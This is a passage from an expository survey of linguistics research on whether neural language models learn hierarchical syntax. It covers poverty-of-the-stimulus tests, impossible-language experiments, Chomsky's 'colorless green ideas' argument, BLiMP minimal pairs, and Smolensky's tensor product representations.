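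Changing the network's design can also help. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, replaced some of a transformer's attention layers with an artificial stack. At each word, the network can add, remove or replace an item on the stack, and it learns when to do so from plain text. The more powerful version tracks many possible sequences of these actions at once, so it doesn't have to commit to one analysis of an unfinished sentence.

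They also used a stricter measure, the probability that the network gives to the complete correct question. A plain transformer usually began with the right auxiliary, but its complete questions fitted the linear rule better. Scores based on the first word, including those of McCoy and Murty, can therefore make a network look more hierarchical than it is. With the more powerful stack, the correct question had an average probability of 32%, compared with a typical 0% in earlier work. McCoy's tree network had reached 69%, but it was given the correct trees. On tense, the stack network still favoured the most recent noun.

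### The text that children hear

These experiments used artificial sentences from small vocabularies. Real text contains many more clues to phrase structure, and Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues tested whether the clues in speech to children are enough to learn hierarchical rules in *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023). They trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next word in transcribed conversations with children from the CHILDES collection, after removing the children's own speech. The training text had about 8.5 million words, slightly fewer than the lowest estimate of what an American child hears by the age of three.

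The networks then scored six possible questions for statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try", for which the correct question is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" They most often gave the best score to "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which copies the first auxiliary to the front and deletes the main one. Two of the six options followed rules based only on phrase structure: the correct question and a version with an extra "did". The LSTMs scored one of these two best 26% of the time and the transformers 27%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

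Further training on turning real statements into questions didn't help. The networks put the right auxiliary first in nearly all ordinary examples, but they favoured the linear rule where the two rules differed. For some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually chose the same word wherever it stood in the sentence, which fits neither rule.

Yedetore and colleagues infer that a learner probably needs a built-in preference for hierarchy to learn from this kind of text as children do. They can't rule out that some general-purpose learner could do so without that preference, and they note that children can also use intonation, meaning and what they see around them.

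Training on more text doesn't quickly lead networks to choose hierarchical rules. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained transformers on between 10 million and 100 million words of speech transcripts and simple writing. At the three smaller sizes, they removed every sentence that directly favoured the correct rules. Accuracy on pairs of correct and incorrect questions was 55.7% with 10 million words and 51.9% with 100 million, compared with 50% for guessing. Restoring the helpful sentences at their natural rate made little difference.

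Even the scores above 50% aren't good evidence of hierarchical rules, because a 5-gram model trained on the same 10 million words got 60.7%. Some of the test must therefore depend on which short sequences of words are common.

The transformers did better on other rules that linguists use in arguments about the poverty of the stimulus. One such rule allows "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" On rules of this type, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 81.5% as the amount of training text grew. So their difficulty with questions doesn't extend to all syntax, though children learned most of the rules from less language than the transformers did.

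Given enough text, networks can learn the question rule. GPT-2, which trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7% on it, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on each of the nine types of test. These scores are little evidence of whether networks are disposed to prefer the hierarchical rule, because such a large corpus contains many sentences that rule out the first-auxiliary rule.

A network might also come to prefer hierarchical rules through experience, for example by learning from one language that agreement depends on phrase structure and applying this to the next. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* They trained networks first on a language with or without sentences showing that agreement is hierarchical, then on English without such sentences. Including these sentences improved English agreement by 1.7 percentage points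 when the first language was German, 1.0 when it was Russian and 0.5 when it was Japanese.

When both stages used English, the gain was 5.5 points. But when the researchers gave the English words new code numbers for the second stage, so that the network couldn't match them to the words from the first, the transfer failed. What the network had learned about agreement was tied to particular words and word pieces, rather than being a general bias towards treating languages as built from phrases.

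### The objection from impossible languages

In 1956 Chomsky argued that finite-state grammars were too weak to describe English. His recent objection to language models is almost the opposite, that they are too flexible. In a 2023 article in the *New York Times*, he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that such models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Andrea Moro and colleagues made a similar claim the same year.

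An impossible language, in this sense, is one that people could not acquire as a native language. Moro's examples have rules based on word positions, such as a marker that always comes a fixed number of words into the sentence. If a model learned such languages as easily as English, its success with English couldn't explain why human languages rely on phrases. Chomsky compared this to a theory of physics that consists of the words "Anything goes", a remark that Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) quote in *Anything Goes?*

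The inference is sound, but its premise is a matter for experiment. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested it by training GPT-2 Small from scratch on the BabyLM text and on altered versions of it. "They clean his very messy bookshelf" shows how the main alterations work, although most of them actually rearranged tokens instead of whole words:

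| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Every second word first, then the rest | They his messy clean very bookshelf |
| Full reversal | bookshelf messy very his clean They |
| Plural marker (P) four words after the verb | They clean his very messy bookshelf P |

Other versions shuffled each sentence at random or used one fixed shuffle for all sentences of the same length. The control version for the marker rule put the marker directly after the verb.

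The unaltered or control version always had the lowest perplexity. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences and then shuffles within short stretches. Reversed text was much closer to English in perplexity. For the marker rules, Kallini and colleagues call the differences "quite minimal", so they also measured the probability each network gave the marker in the right place. This was highest when the marker came directly after the verb. The networks also learned to count four words, but less well.

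The random shuffles are an unfair test because they add uncertainty that no learner could remove. The fixed shuffles and the reversals are fairer because each English sentence has exactly one altered form, with the same number of tokens and the same probability. A perfect predictor would therefore have the same perplexity on both versions, so any difference must come from the network and its training. The strong claim that these models learn possible and impossible languages equally well is therefore false for GPT-2 Small.

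### What the networks prefer

A model could prefer English to shuffled English without preferring phrases. Kallini and colleagues attribute the preference to information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. Shuffling separates such words, while full reversal leaves them just as close. *Language Re-generation* (2026) cites later work that found locality to be the main reason some of these languages are harder to learn than others.

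The marker languages come closest to what Moro had in mind, but the control doesn't need phrases either, since "directly after the verb" is also a rule about position. Tim Hunter made this kind of criticism in a 2025 article, which *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) lists among its references. According to the title of Hunter's article, Kallini and colleagues "do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones" (a constituent is a phrase). The experiment shows that the network learned a rule about neighbouring words more easily than one about counting, but it doesn't compare counting with hierarchy.

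Later experiments produced similar results for English but less consistent ones for other languages. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found that models learned natural language more efficiently. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues reproduced Kallini's ranking exactly with a smaller corpus, then trained GPT-2 Small on translations of the same text into 12 languages. In 11 of them, the natural version had lower perplexity than all its shuffled and reversed versions. In Italian, the version with neighbouring tokens swapped had very slightly lower perplexity than the natural one.

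*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that perplexity did not cleanly separate natural languages from impossible ones when the languages were pooled. Natural Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three tokens. Each language also resembled its own impossible versions more than it resembled other languages, and the models often did better on the impossible versions. These results are a serious problem for inferring human limits from perplexity. But perplexity also depends on how a language divides its information into words and tokens, so it may be unreasonable to expect a single cut-off for all languages.

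Yang, Aoyama and colleagues also tried word orders that no known language uses within noun phrases, such as "books three the fantastically interesting". Text with these orders had lower perplexity than natural text. The researchers suggest that the altered text was more predictable because it followed one strict order where real languages allow some variety. Even a perfect predictor would have lower perplexity on such text, so the perplexities here don't show what the network is disposed to learn. In a separate test of whether networks preferred the order they had trained on, those trained on the unattested orders did worse than those trained on natural text.

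Larger models narrow the gap. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained models of several sizes on 10 million words of altered BabyLM text. The table shows how much higher the perplexity was than for the matching control:

| Altered version | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
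| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Every second token first | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Reversed after a random point | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely less on syntax and more on meaning, and that this brings the evidence closer to Chomsky's position. But the Llama and Qwen models had already trained on 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text, so they were learning a disguised version of languages they had already learned, which is a different task from learning an impossible language from scratch.

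Size can't be the whole explanation. The smallest Qwen model has a sixth as many parameters as the Llama model, yet its gap is smaller in every row. To separate size from earlier training, researchers would have to train large models from scratch on the altered text.

### Does the objection succeed?

Some critics think that learning even some impossible languages disqualifies language models as models of human learning. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that a model of human learning should fail on languages that people can't learn, and that language models learned several such languages easily. It adds that language models need far more text than children do.

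Futrell and Mahowald, who also co-wrote the Kallini study, reply that people have the same flexibility. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real language. That weakens any argument based only on models' success at learning impossible languages. But the participants already had a native language, so the experiment doesn't show what a child would do with an impossible first language.

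The evidence from humans for a boundary between possible and impossible languages comes largely from brain imaging. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes experiments on whether part of Broca's area, a region involved in syntax, responds the same way to rules about structure and rules about position. According to *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), impossible structures progressively inhibit the brain's language networks. Differences in brain activity are hard to compare with differences in perplexity. The 2025 paper also objects that Kallini's ordering of languages from more to less possible is arbitrary, because no theory specifies how far apart the languages should be.

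The critics have good reason to say that the preferences of these networks don't match the limits linguists propose for people. A bias towards nearby words may help explain some features of language, but it doesn't explain why questions move the main auxiliary instead of the first. Futrell and Mahowald accept that learning needs biases, and argue only that these can be softer and less specific to language than Chomsky supposed.

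None of this would show that networks can't learn hierarchical syntax. A system that could learn every language equally well would be a poor theory of why human languages are as they are, but it could still learn English, including its phrase structure. The "fatal flaw" that Collobert and colleagues discussed was a lack of ability, and the objection from impossible languages isn't evidence of that.

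However, the 2011 model does fit Chomsky's description in one case. It would, on average, learn English and backwards English equally fast. Reversing the whole training text reverses every 11-word window and leaves the middle word in the middle. The hidden layer has separate weights for each of the 11 positions, so swapping the weights for the first and last positions, the second and second-last, and so on gives a network that scores each reversed window exactly as the original scored the normal one. Each network therefore has the same ranking loss on its own text, and the random starting weights favour neither direction.

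## Whether scores place grammatical strings above ungrammatical ones

Chomsky's 1956 paper makes a second argument against statistical models, separate from its proof about finite-state grammars. Suppose someone sorted all the strings of a given length by how closely they approximate English statistically, as an n-gram model would. Chomsky expected grammatical and ungrammatical strings to be "scattered throughout the list, from top to bottom", and concluded that statistical approximation was irrelevant to grammar. If this holds for every kind of statistical score, training a model to rank text looks like a hopeless way to teach it grammar.

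### Colorless green ideas

Chomsky illustrated the argument with two strings:

- colorless green ideas sleep furiously
- furiously sleep ideas green colorless

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsensical but grammatical, while its reversal is ungrammatical. Speakers read the sentence aloud with normal intonation but read the reversal like a list, with a falling tone on each word. Chomsky assumed that no two words of the sentence had ever occurred together. He claimed that no n-gram model could distinguish the two strings.

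The assumption about word pairs was slightly wrong. Kornai, in *The counterrevolutionary*, reports finding "colorless green" in a mining journal from 1887, "ideas sleep" in a book from 1868 and "sleep furiously" in one from 1932. But these pairs are extremely rare, and any corpus lacks a huge number of acceptable word combinations, so finding these three in old texts doesn't adequately answer the argument.

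Pereira points out that Chomsky tacitly assumed that a statistical model must give zero probability to anything it has never seen. This is true if the model uses relative frequencies. If "green" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "ideas" never follows it, the estimate for "ideas" after "green" is 0/1,000, and a single zero makes the probability of the whole sentence zero. But a corpus is only a sample of the language, so a count of zero doesn't mean an event is impossible. Smoothing corrects for this by moving a little probability from events in the sample to events missing from it. The crudest method adds one to every count, which, with a dictionary of 10,000 words, gives "ideas" a probability of 1/11,000 after "green". A better method, due to Turing and Good, had already been published in 1953.

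Adding one to every count doesn't rescue Chomsky's sentence, though. It gives the same probability to every word that never followed "green", whether the word is a noun or an adverb. Pereira used a bigram model, which looks back only one word, but he put a hidden word class between each word and the next:

p(next word | current word) = Σ (over c) p(c | current word) × p(next word | c)

Here c is one of 16 classes. Training adjusts the probabilities to fit newspaper text, without any labels for which words belong together, and words that occur in similar places end up with similar classes. For 10,000 words, the model has about 320,000 numbers to estimate, while a table of all word pairs has 100 million.

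Some invented figures show how this helps. Suppose that after "green" the model gives a probability of 0.5 to a class that mostly produces nouns, and that this class produces "ideas" with a probability of 0.002. Ignoring the other classes, "ideas" has a probability of 0.001 after "green", even if "green ideas" never appears in the training text. After "ideas", a class that mostly produces adjectives might have a probability of only 0.02. If that class produces "green" with a probability of 0.001, "green" has a probability of 0.00002 after "ideas", which is 50 times lower.

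In Pereira's trained model, Chomsky's sentence was about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal, which averages to a factor of about 21 for each of the four steps from one word to the next. So Chomsky was wrong to claim that no such model could distinguish the two strings. However, his example is a very easy test of syntax. In the sequence adjective, adjective, noun, verb, adverb, each word class commonly follows the one before it, which isn't true of the reverse sequence. A model can therefore pass with 16 word classes and a memory of one word, without representing phrases.

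People can also generalise to word pairs they have never met. In *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited*, Reali, Dale and Christiansen (2005) asked 49 students to copy four-letter strings in what was presented as a memory experiment. The letters stood for the adjectives, nouns, verbs and adverbs of an artificial grammar, and some grammatical pairs never occurred in the strings they copied. When the students later judged which new strings were similar to the old ones, they accepted a grammatical string made entirely of new pairs 59% of the time and ungrammatical strings about 28% of the time. In a companion experiment, a small recurrent network trained to predict the next word in similar artificial sentences made better predictions for a grammatical sentence made entirely of new pairs than for the same words scrambled or reversed.

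### Predicting people's ratings

Even a well-smoothed probability can't serve directly as a measure of grammaticality. Clark, Giorgolo and Lappin (2013) prove in *Towards a Statistical Model of Grammaticality* that any fixed probability cut-off allows only a finite number of grammatical sentences. The probabilities of all strings add up to one, so at most a million strings can have a probability of one in a million or more. Long sentences and sentences with rare words also have low probabilities, even when they are grammatical.

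In their experiments, the log probabilities of real sentences overlapped completely with those of the same sentences reversed. After they corrected the scores for sentence length or word frequency, the best corrected score distinguished real sentences from reversed ones with 98.9% accuracy. When they swapped only two words, three positions apart, the best accuracy was 79.1%. Some of these errors occurred because the swap produced good English, such as "He glanced round the bar from the door."

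A common correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR = (log P(S) − log P_u(S)) / |S|

P(S) is the probability that the model gives to sentence S, P_u(S) is the product of the overall frequencies of its words, and |S| is its length. If a four-word sentence has a log P(S) of −20 and a log P_u(S) of −32, its score is (−20 + 32)/4 = 3. Replacing one word with a rarer one might lower both log probabilities by 4, to −24 and −36, and the score would still be 3.

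Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, used such scores to predict how acceptable people find a sentence. They machine-translated 500 sentences from the British National Corpus into four other languages and back, which damaged many of them to varying degrees. People then rated the 500 originals and 2,000 translations. The best model, a recurrent network trained only on ordinary text, had a correlation of 0.53 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect. But people also disagree about acceptability, and according to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), several of the models agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other.

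Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, doubted that such models could compete with linguists' grammars. They accepted that Chomsky's example fails, since even a plain trigram model makes the sentence about 38 times as probable as its reversal. But they wanted harder tests than the accidents of machine translation. They trained trigram models and a recurrent network on the same 100-million-word corpus, and compared SLOR scores with people's judgments of three collections:

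- 300 types of sentence from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, in grammatical and ungrammatical pairs
- 230 types from a syntax textbook
- all 120 possible orders of the five words in Chomsky's sentence

People compared every possible pair of the 120 orderings of Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and chose the better string in each pair. Their 28,560 answers were converted into a rating for each string with the Elo system, which ranks chess players by their wins and losses. Three orderings were rated higher than Chomsky's, including "green colorless ideas sleep furiously".

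| Measure | Journal | Textbook | Chomsky's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in ratings explained by the models' scores | 13–15% | 27–31% | 10–20% |
| The same, with scores reduced to two categories | 14–18% | 26–29% | not tested |
| Variation explained by the linguists' two categories | 61% | 75% | not tested |
| Comparisons the models got wrong | 23–24% | 12–15% | 12–35% |

A simple division into grammatical and ungrammatical therefore explained far more of the variation in people's ratings than the models' scores did. On the reorderings of Chomsky's sentence, the recurrent network got 12% of the comparisons wrong and the trigram models 35%, but using the better model didn't help on the journal examples.

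The comparison is somewhat generous to the linguists. Their categories for the journal examples come from the asterisks and question marks printed in the articles, which already record the authors' judgments. As Sprouse and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has combined the partial analyses in those articles into a single grammar, so 61% is an estimate of what such a grammar might achieve. The last row of the table includes only journal and textbook pairs on which the public had significantly agreed with the linguists, so the linguists could not have got any of them wrong. The models also had an advantage, because the researchers gave them the most favourable dividing line between the two categories.

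The two groups also wanted different things from a theory. In *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, Lappin and Lau replied by restating their claims that acceptability is inherently a matter of degree and that models trained on ordinary text can predict it with encouraging accuracy. Sprouse and colleagues regard differences of degree mostly as unwanted effects of mental processes other than grammar, which experiments should cancel out.

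More recent models predict ratings considerably better. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews the later experiments. In 2020, scores from the transformers BERT and XLNet correlated with people's ratings at 0.70 to 0.74. In 2026, Jang and colleagues used sentences published after the models' training, so the models could not have memorised them. The adjusted log probabilities of three open models correlated with people's ratings at 0.72 to 0.79. When the researchers asked models to rate the sentences instead, ChatGPT-4o's ratings had the highest correlation with people's, at 0.89. These figures come from different sentences and different kinds of correlation, so they give only a rough idea of progress. They also don't isolate syntax, because a sentence mangled by machine translation can sound bad for many reasons.

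### Minimal pairs

Minimal pairs give much better control over what is wrong with a sentence. They test whether a trained model scores the original sentence above a copy with one small change, which is the same comparison the ranking criterion uses in training. A linguist chooses the change in a minimal pair, whereas the 2011 training program picked a replacement word at random.

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg made pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 2016 by switching verbs in Wikipedia sentences between singular and plural. Their LSTM was highly accurate overall, but accuracy fell as the number of distracting nouns between subject and verb increased. Gulordava and colleagues extended the agreement test to nonsense sentences in 2018, so that a network couldn't use meaning to predict the verb form.

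BLiMP, the collection of pairs that many BabyLM entrants use, extended the method beyond agreement. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, wrote templates for 67 types of pair and filled them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. To check the result, they asked 20 people to choose the better sentence in a sample of the pairs. The majority agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individuals 88.6% of the time. These are some of the percentages from the original tests, where guessing would score 50%:

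| Area | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Irregular forms ("broke", not "broken") | 79.5 | 89.1 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Words such as "ever" | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Islands | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |

Islands are phrases that a question word can't move out of. English allows "Which bikes is John fixing?" but not "Which is John fixing bikes?", because "which" can't move out of "which bikes".

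The 5-gram model was trained on 3.1 billion words, about 37 times as many as the LSTM, but scored much lower overall. Counting short word sequences is therefore not enough to do well on BLiMP. GPT-2 scored within two points of individual people on agreement, but 14 points below them on islands.

### Winning for the wrong reason

A correct answer on a minimal pair doesn't show how the model reached it. The 5-gram model uses only the previous four words, yet it got almost 80% of the irregular forms right. Warstadt and colleagues tested its dependence on neighbouring words by adding an adjective, which changed "that man" against "that men" to "that nice man" against "that nice men". Its accuracy fell by an average of 35 points, while the accuracy of the neural models fell by only three to five.

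Distracting nouns also made the neural models less accurate. In "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", the singular noun "Cheryl" comes just before the plural verb. Nouns like this lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 22 points and the LSTM's by 20, though another transformer, Transformer-XL, lost only five. All three stayed above chance, so they weren't simply matching the verb to the most recent noun. But GPT-2 and the LSTM didn't consistently find the subject, or their accuracy wouldn't have fallen so far.

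A model can also win because of words after the verb. Take "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous", an example from Warstadt and colleagues, with some invented probabilities:

| | Verb after "the cats" | "numerous" after the verb | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| are | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| is | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.000003 |

This model gives the wrong verb a higher probability than the right one, but it still gives the right sentence a higher probability overall because "are numerous" is a more common phrase than "is numerous". Comparing only the verbs' probabilities would reveal the mistake. Warstadt and colleagues tried both methods and found broadly similar results across many types of sentence pair, with larger differences for some models in some areas of grammar.

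A good score on one kind of sentence pair can give a misleading impression of what a model has learned, but results on related pairs can reveal whether it has learned a general rule. In "Brett knew what many waiters find", the word "what" stands for the missing object of "find". English requires this gap after "what" but forbids it after "that", so "Brett knew that many waiters find" is ungrammatical. The models in the original BLiMP tests usually scored the grammatical sentence higher when the other sentence lacked a necessary gap, but failed to do so when the other sentence had a gap it shouldn't have. A model that had learned to connect "what" with its gap should have done well on both.

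The templates are another weakness. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that they often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already argued that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so implausibility can't explain the difference in their scores. The lack of variety is harder to dismiss, because success on a thousand sentences from one template may depend on some feature of that template.

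### Recent models

A much larger model doesn't necessarily get every pair right. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) tested the smallest GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, which has over 500 times as many parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Both scored roughly 80% on standard minimal-pair comparisons. The best current models can do better, at least on some rules, as GPT-5.4 did in the poverty-of-the-stimulus tests.

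Agreement inside nested clauses is the most relevant test for hierarchical syntax, and there the results depend heavily on how researchers run it. Lappin describes an experiment from 2022 in which Lakretz and colleagues gave versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa sentences such as these:

- The keys that the man holds are for his car.
- The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car.

The models were almost perfect at making "holds" agree with "man" in the short version of the sentence. Adding "near the cabinet" lowered their accuracy to below chance, and people generally do better than that.

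Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people in such experiments had received instructions, while the models had not. In 2024 he put two example sentences before each test item. A 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla then did at least as well as people, and a 70-billion-parameter version did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Eight examples improved both further. Two sentences probably couldn't teach a model how nested agreement works, so the models had probably learned most of it already. But Lampinen also used larger models than Lakretz and colleagues, so the examples may not explain all of the difference between their results.

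*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) cites work by Roni Katzir in which a large language model preferred a likely but ungrammatical continuation to a grammatical one. Critics such as Katzir take this as evidence that the models can't distinguish likelihood from grammaticality.

### What you mean and how you say it

Hu and colleagues offer a theory of why a model might make such choices even if it has learned the grammar. They treat every string as an attempt to express a message, which usually follows the grammar but sometimes contains an error. The probability of a string s is then

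P(s) = Σ (over m and g) P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

where m is the message, and g is 1 if the speaker expresses it grammatically and 0 if not. They assume that errors are rare, that a faulty string usually resembles the correct one, and that no much more common sentence lies just as close to it. Under these assumptions, the sum is approximately

log P(correct string) ≈ log P(m)

log P(string with one error) ≈ log P(m) − c

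where c is the cost of an error and is roughly the same for different messages. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message and leaves only c. This is the justification for using minimal pairs.

Without pairs, the message can easily outweigh the error. Suppose that an error makes a string 1,000 times less probable, and compare four strings of five words each:

| String | Probability of the message | Probability of the string |
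|---|---|---|
| Hungry young children eat quickly | 10^−12 | 10^−12 |
| Hungry young children eats quickly | 10^−12 | 10^−15 |
| Colorless green ideas sleep furiously | 10^−22 | 10^−22 |
| Colorless green ideas sleeps furiously | 10^−22 | 10^−25 |

Each correct sentence is 1,000 times as probable as its faulty version, so this imaginary model gets both pairs right. But when the sentences are listed in order of probability, they alternate between grammatical and ungrammatical, so no cut-off can separate the two kinds. Real models behave similarly. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

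Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, and most of its predictions held:

- The two log probabilities within a pair rose and fell together, and this link was weaker when the two sentences differed more in meaning.
- A larger gap in log probability went with a larger gap in people's acceptability ratings. In English this link also weakened as the meanings diverged, but in Chinese there was no clear sign of that.
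- Probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical strings poorly once the researchers ignored the pairing and pooled all the English strings.

For the pooled strings, they calculated how often a random grammatical string scored higher than a random ungrammatical one; guessing would give 0.5. None of five kinds of score, including SLOR, got above 0.75 with either GPT-2 or Llama-3-70B. Even the best score therefore misordered at least a quarter of these pairs, compared with about a fifth of the matched pairs. The theory might suggest a larger difference, but the error on pooled strings could be more than a quarter, and the best methods had already corrected for length.

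Chomsky's prediction about the list therefore still holds after nearly seventy years of better models. His conclusion that statistics are irrelevant to grammar doesn't follow from it. Even a model that perfectly represented English grammar, and also what people tend to talk about, would scatter grammatical and ungrammatical strings through the list in the same way.

The theory also helps explain what the 2011 scores measure. Replacing "are" with "is" doesn't change the message, but most random replacements do. A model that scores "The cat ate the fish" above "The cloud ate the fish" has learned about cats and clouds, not syntax, and the ranking criterion rewards this just as it rewards learning syntax. Sorting unrelated windows by score would make even less sense than sorting them by probability, because the criterion sets no common scale for them. It never directly compares Chomsky's sentence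 with its reversal, because it compares windows that differ only in the middle word, and these two share that word but differ in the other four.

### Judging one sentence at a time

Evelina Leivada and colleagues object that a speaker can reject "furiously sleep ideas green colorless" without first hearing the correct version, while a model needs the comparison. They regard this as a real difference between models and people. Hu and colleagues reply that a test should suit whoever takes it, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. This is a good defence of minimal pairs as a test of what a model has learned, but it doesn't make string probability a substitute for the judgment people can make about a single sentence.

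A network may still contain the information needed for such a judgment. Li and Kim looked for it in 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters, using a probe, a small model that reads a property out of a network's internal numbers. Theirs is about as simple as a probe can be:

1. Run grammatical and ungrammatical sentences through the network and record its last layer of numbers at the final punctuation mark.
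2. Average these numbers for each group, and subtract the ungrammatical average from the grammatical one. The result is a direction in the space of possible numbers.
3. Classify a new sentence by how far its numbers point in that direction, with the same cut-off for every sentence.

The researchers built the probe from examples in linguistics articles and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. It did clearly better than a control on only 13% of the 67 types of sentence pair with the smallest network, but on 94% with Qwen3-14B. Using the probe to judge single sentences was generally less accurate than comparing the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair. When the probe was also used to compare the two sentences, it did better than probability in some of the larger networks, by up to about seven percentage points.

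To check whether the probe was only measuring probability, Li and Kim built new probes from the least probable grammatical sentences and the most probable ungrammatical ones, so that relying on probability would lead to wrong answers. No network's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points. They also tested whether the probes responded to other things that make a sentence sound odd, such as an implausible event or a false statement. Probes built from one kind of grammatical contrast worked in 56% of tests on other grammatical contrasts, but in only 11% of tests on these other properties. The direction they found therefore seems to reflect mostly grammar and, to a lesser extent, plausibility.

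## Syntactic structure inside trained networks

Minimal pairs test a network's choices, but the objection Collobert and colleagues raised, a "lack of hierarchical representation", concerns how a network stores a sentence. A network could lack such a representation because no pattern of numbers can represent a tree, or because training doesn't produce the right pattern. Cognitive scientists argued over the first possibility decades before anyone could test the second on a large network.

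### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that the mind is not a neural network, though it might run on one. Their subject was human thought, but their argument depends on the claim that representations in neural networks have no constituents, meaning parts that are themselves representations.

They compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first, which they call Classical, writes symbols on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the same rule works on much longer expressions because it depends only on their form. The second machine is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" activates a node labelled "A". Only the labels have structure, and changing them would not affect how the network runs.

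Distributed representations don't automatically solve this problem, because part of a pattern spread over 1,000 units need not represent part of the sentence.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence that people have structured representations is what they call systematicity. Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might well know one sentence without the other. Speakers know both because the two sentences have the same parts and the same structure, with a noun phrase on each side of a verb. If a network stored each sentence as a separate, unstructured pattern, learning the first would not guarantee that it could handle the second.

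Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the argument assumes networks avoid structured representations, when many researchers were trying to build such representations into them. One of these attempts mathematically answers whether distributed numbers can represent a tree.

### Binding words to positions

Adding two word vectors, the obvious way to combine them, loses the structure of the sentence. If "dogs" is (1, 2) and "cats" is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) in both "Dogs chase cats" and "Cats chase dogs".

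Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives each word and each position in the tree a vector. He takes the tensor product of each word's vector and its position's vector, multiplying every number in one by every number in the other, and then adds the results for all the words.

In the tree (dogs (chase cats)), "dogs" is the left branch, and "cats" is the right branch of the right branch. We assign these two positions the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and we leave out the verb to keep the example small.

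1. Binding "dogs" to its position gives 1×1, 1×1, 2×1 and 2×1, or (1, 1, 2, 2).
2. Binding "cats" to its position gives 3×1, 3×(−1), 1×1 and 1×(−1), or (3, −3, 1, −1).
3. The sum, (4, −2, 3, 1), represents both words in their places.
4. To find the word in the first position, average the first two numbers and then the last two. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is the vector for "dogs".

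Taking half the difference within each pair, instead of the average, gives (3, 1), the vector for "cats". "Cats chase dogs" becomes (4, 2, 3, −1), so the two sentences no longer have the same representation.

In general, a structure with words fᵢ in positions rᵢ has the representation

S = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

where ⊗ is the tensor product. Smolensky proved that every word can be recovered exactly if the position vectors are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For each position there is then a vector uⱼ whose dot product with rⱼ is 1 and with every other position vector is 0, and applying it to S leaves only fⱼ. In the example, the vector for the first position is (½, ½), which is why averaging works.

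All four numbers in the example depend on both words, so the representation is fully distributed, yet it records which word is where. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that distribution doesn't guarantee structure, but the example shows that a distributed representation can have it.

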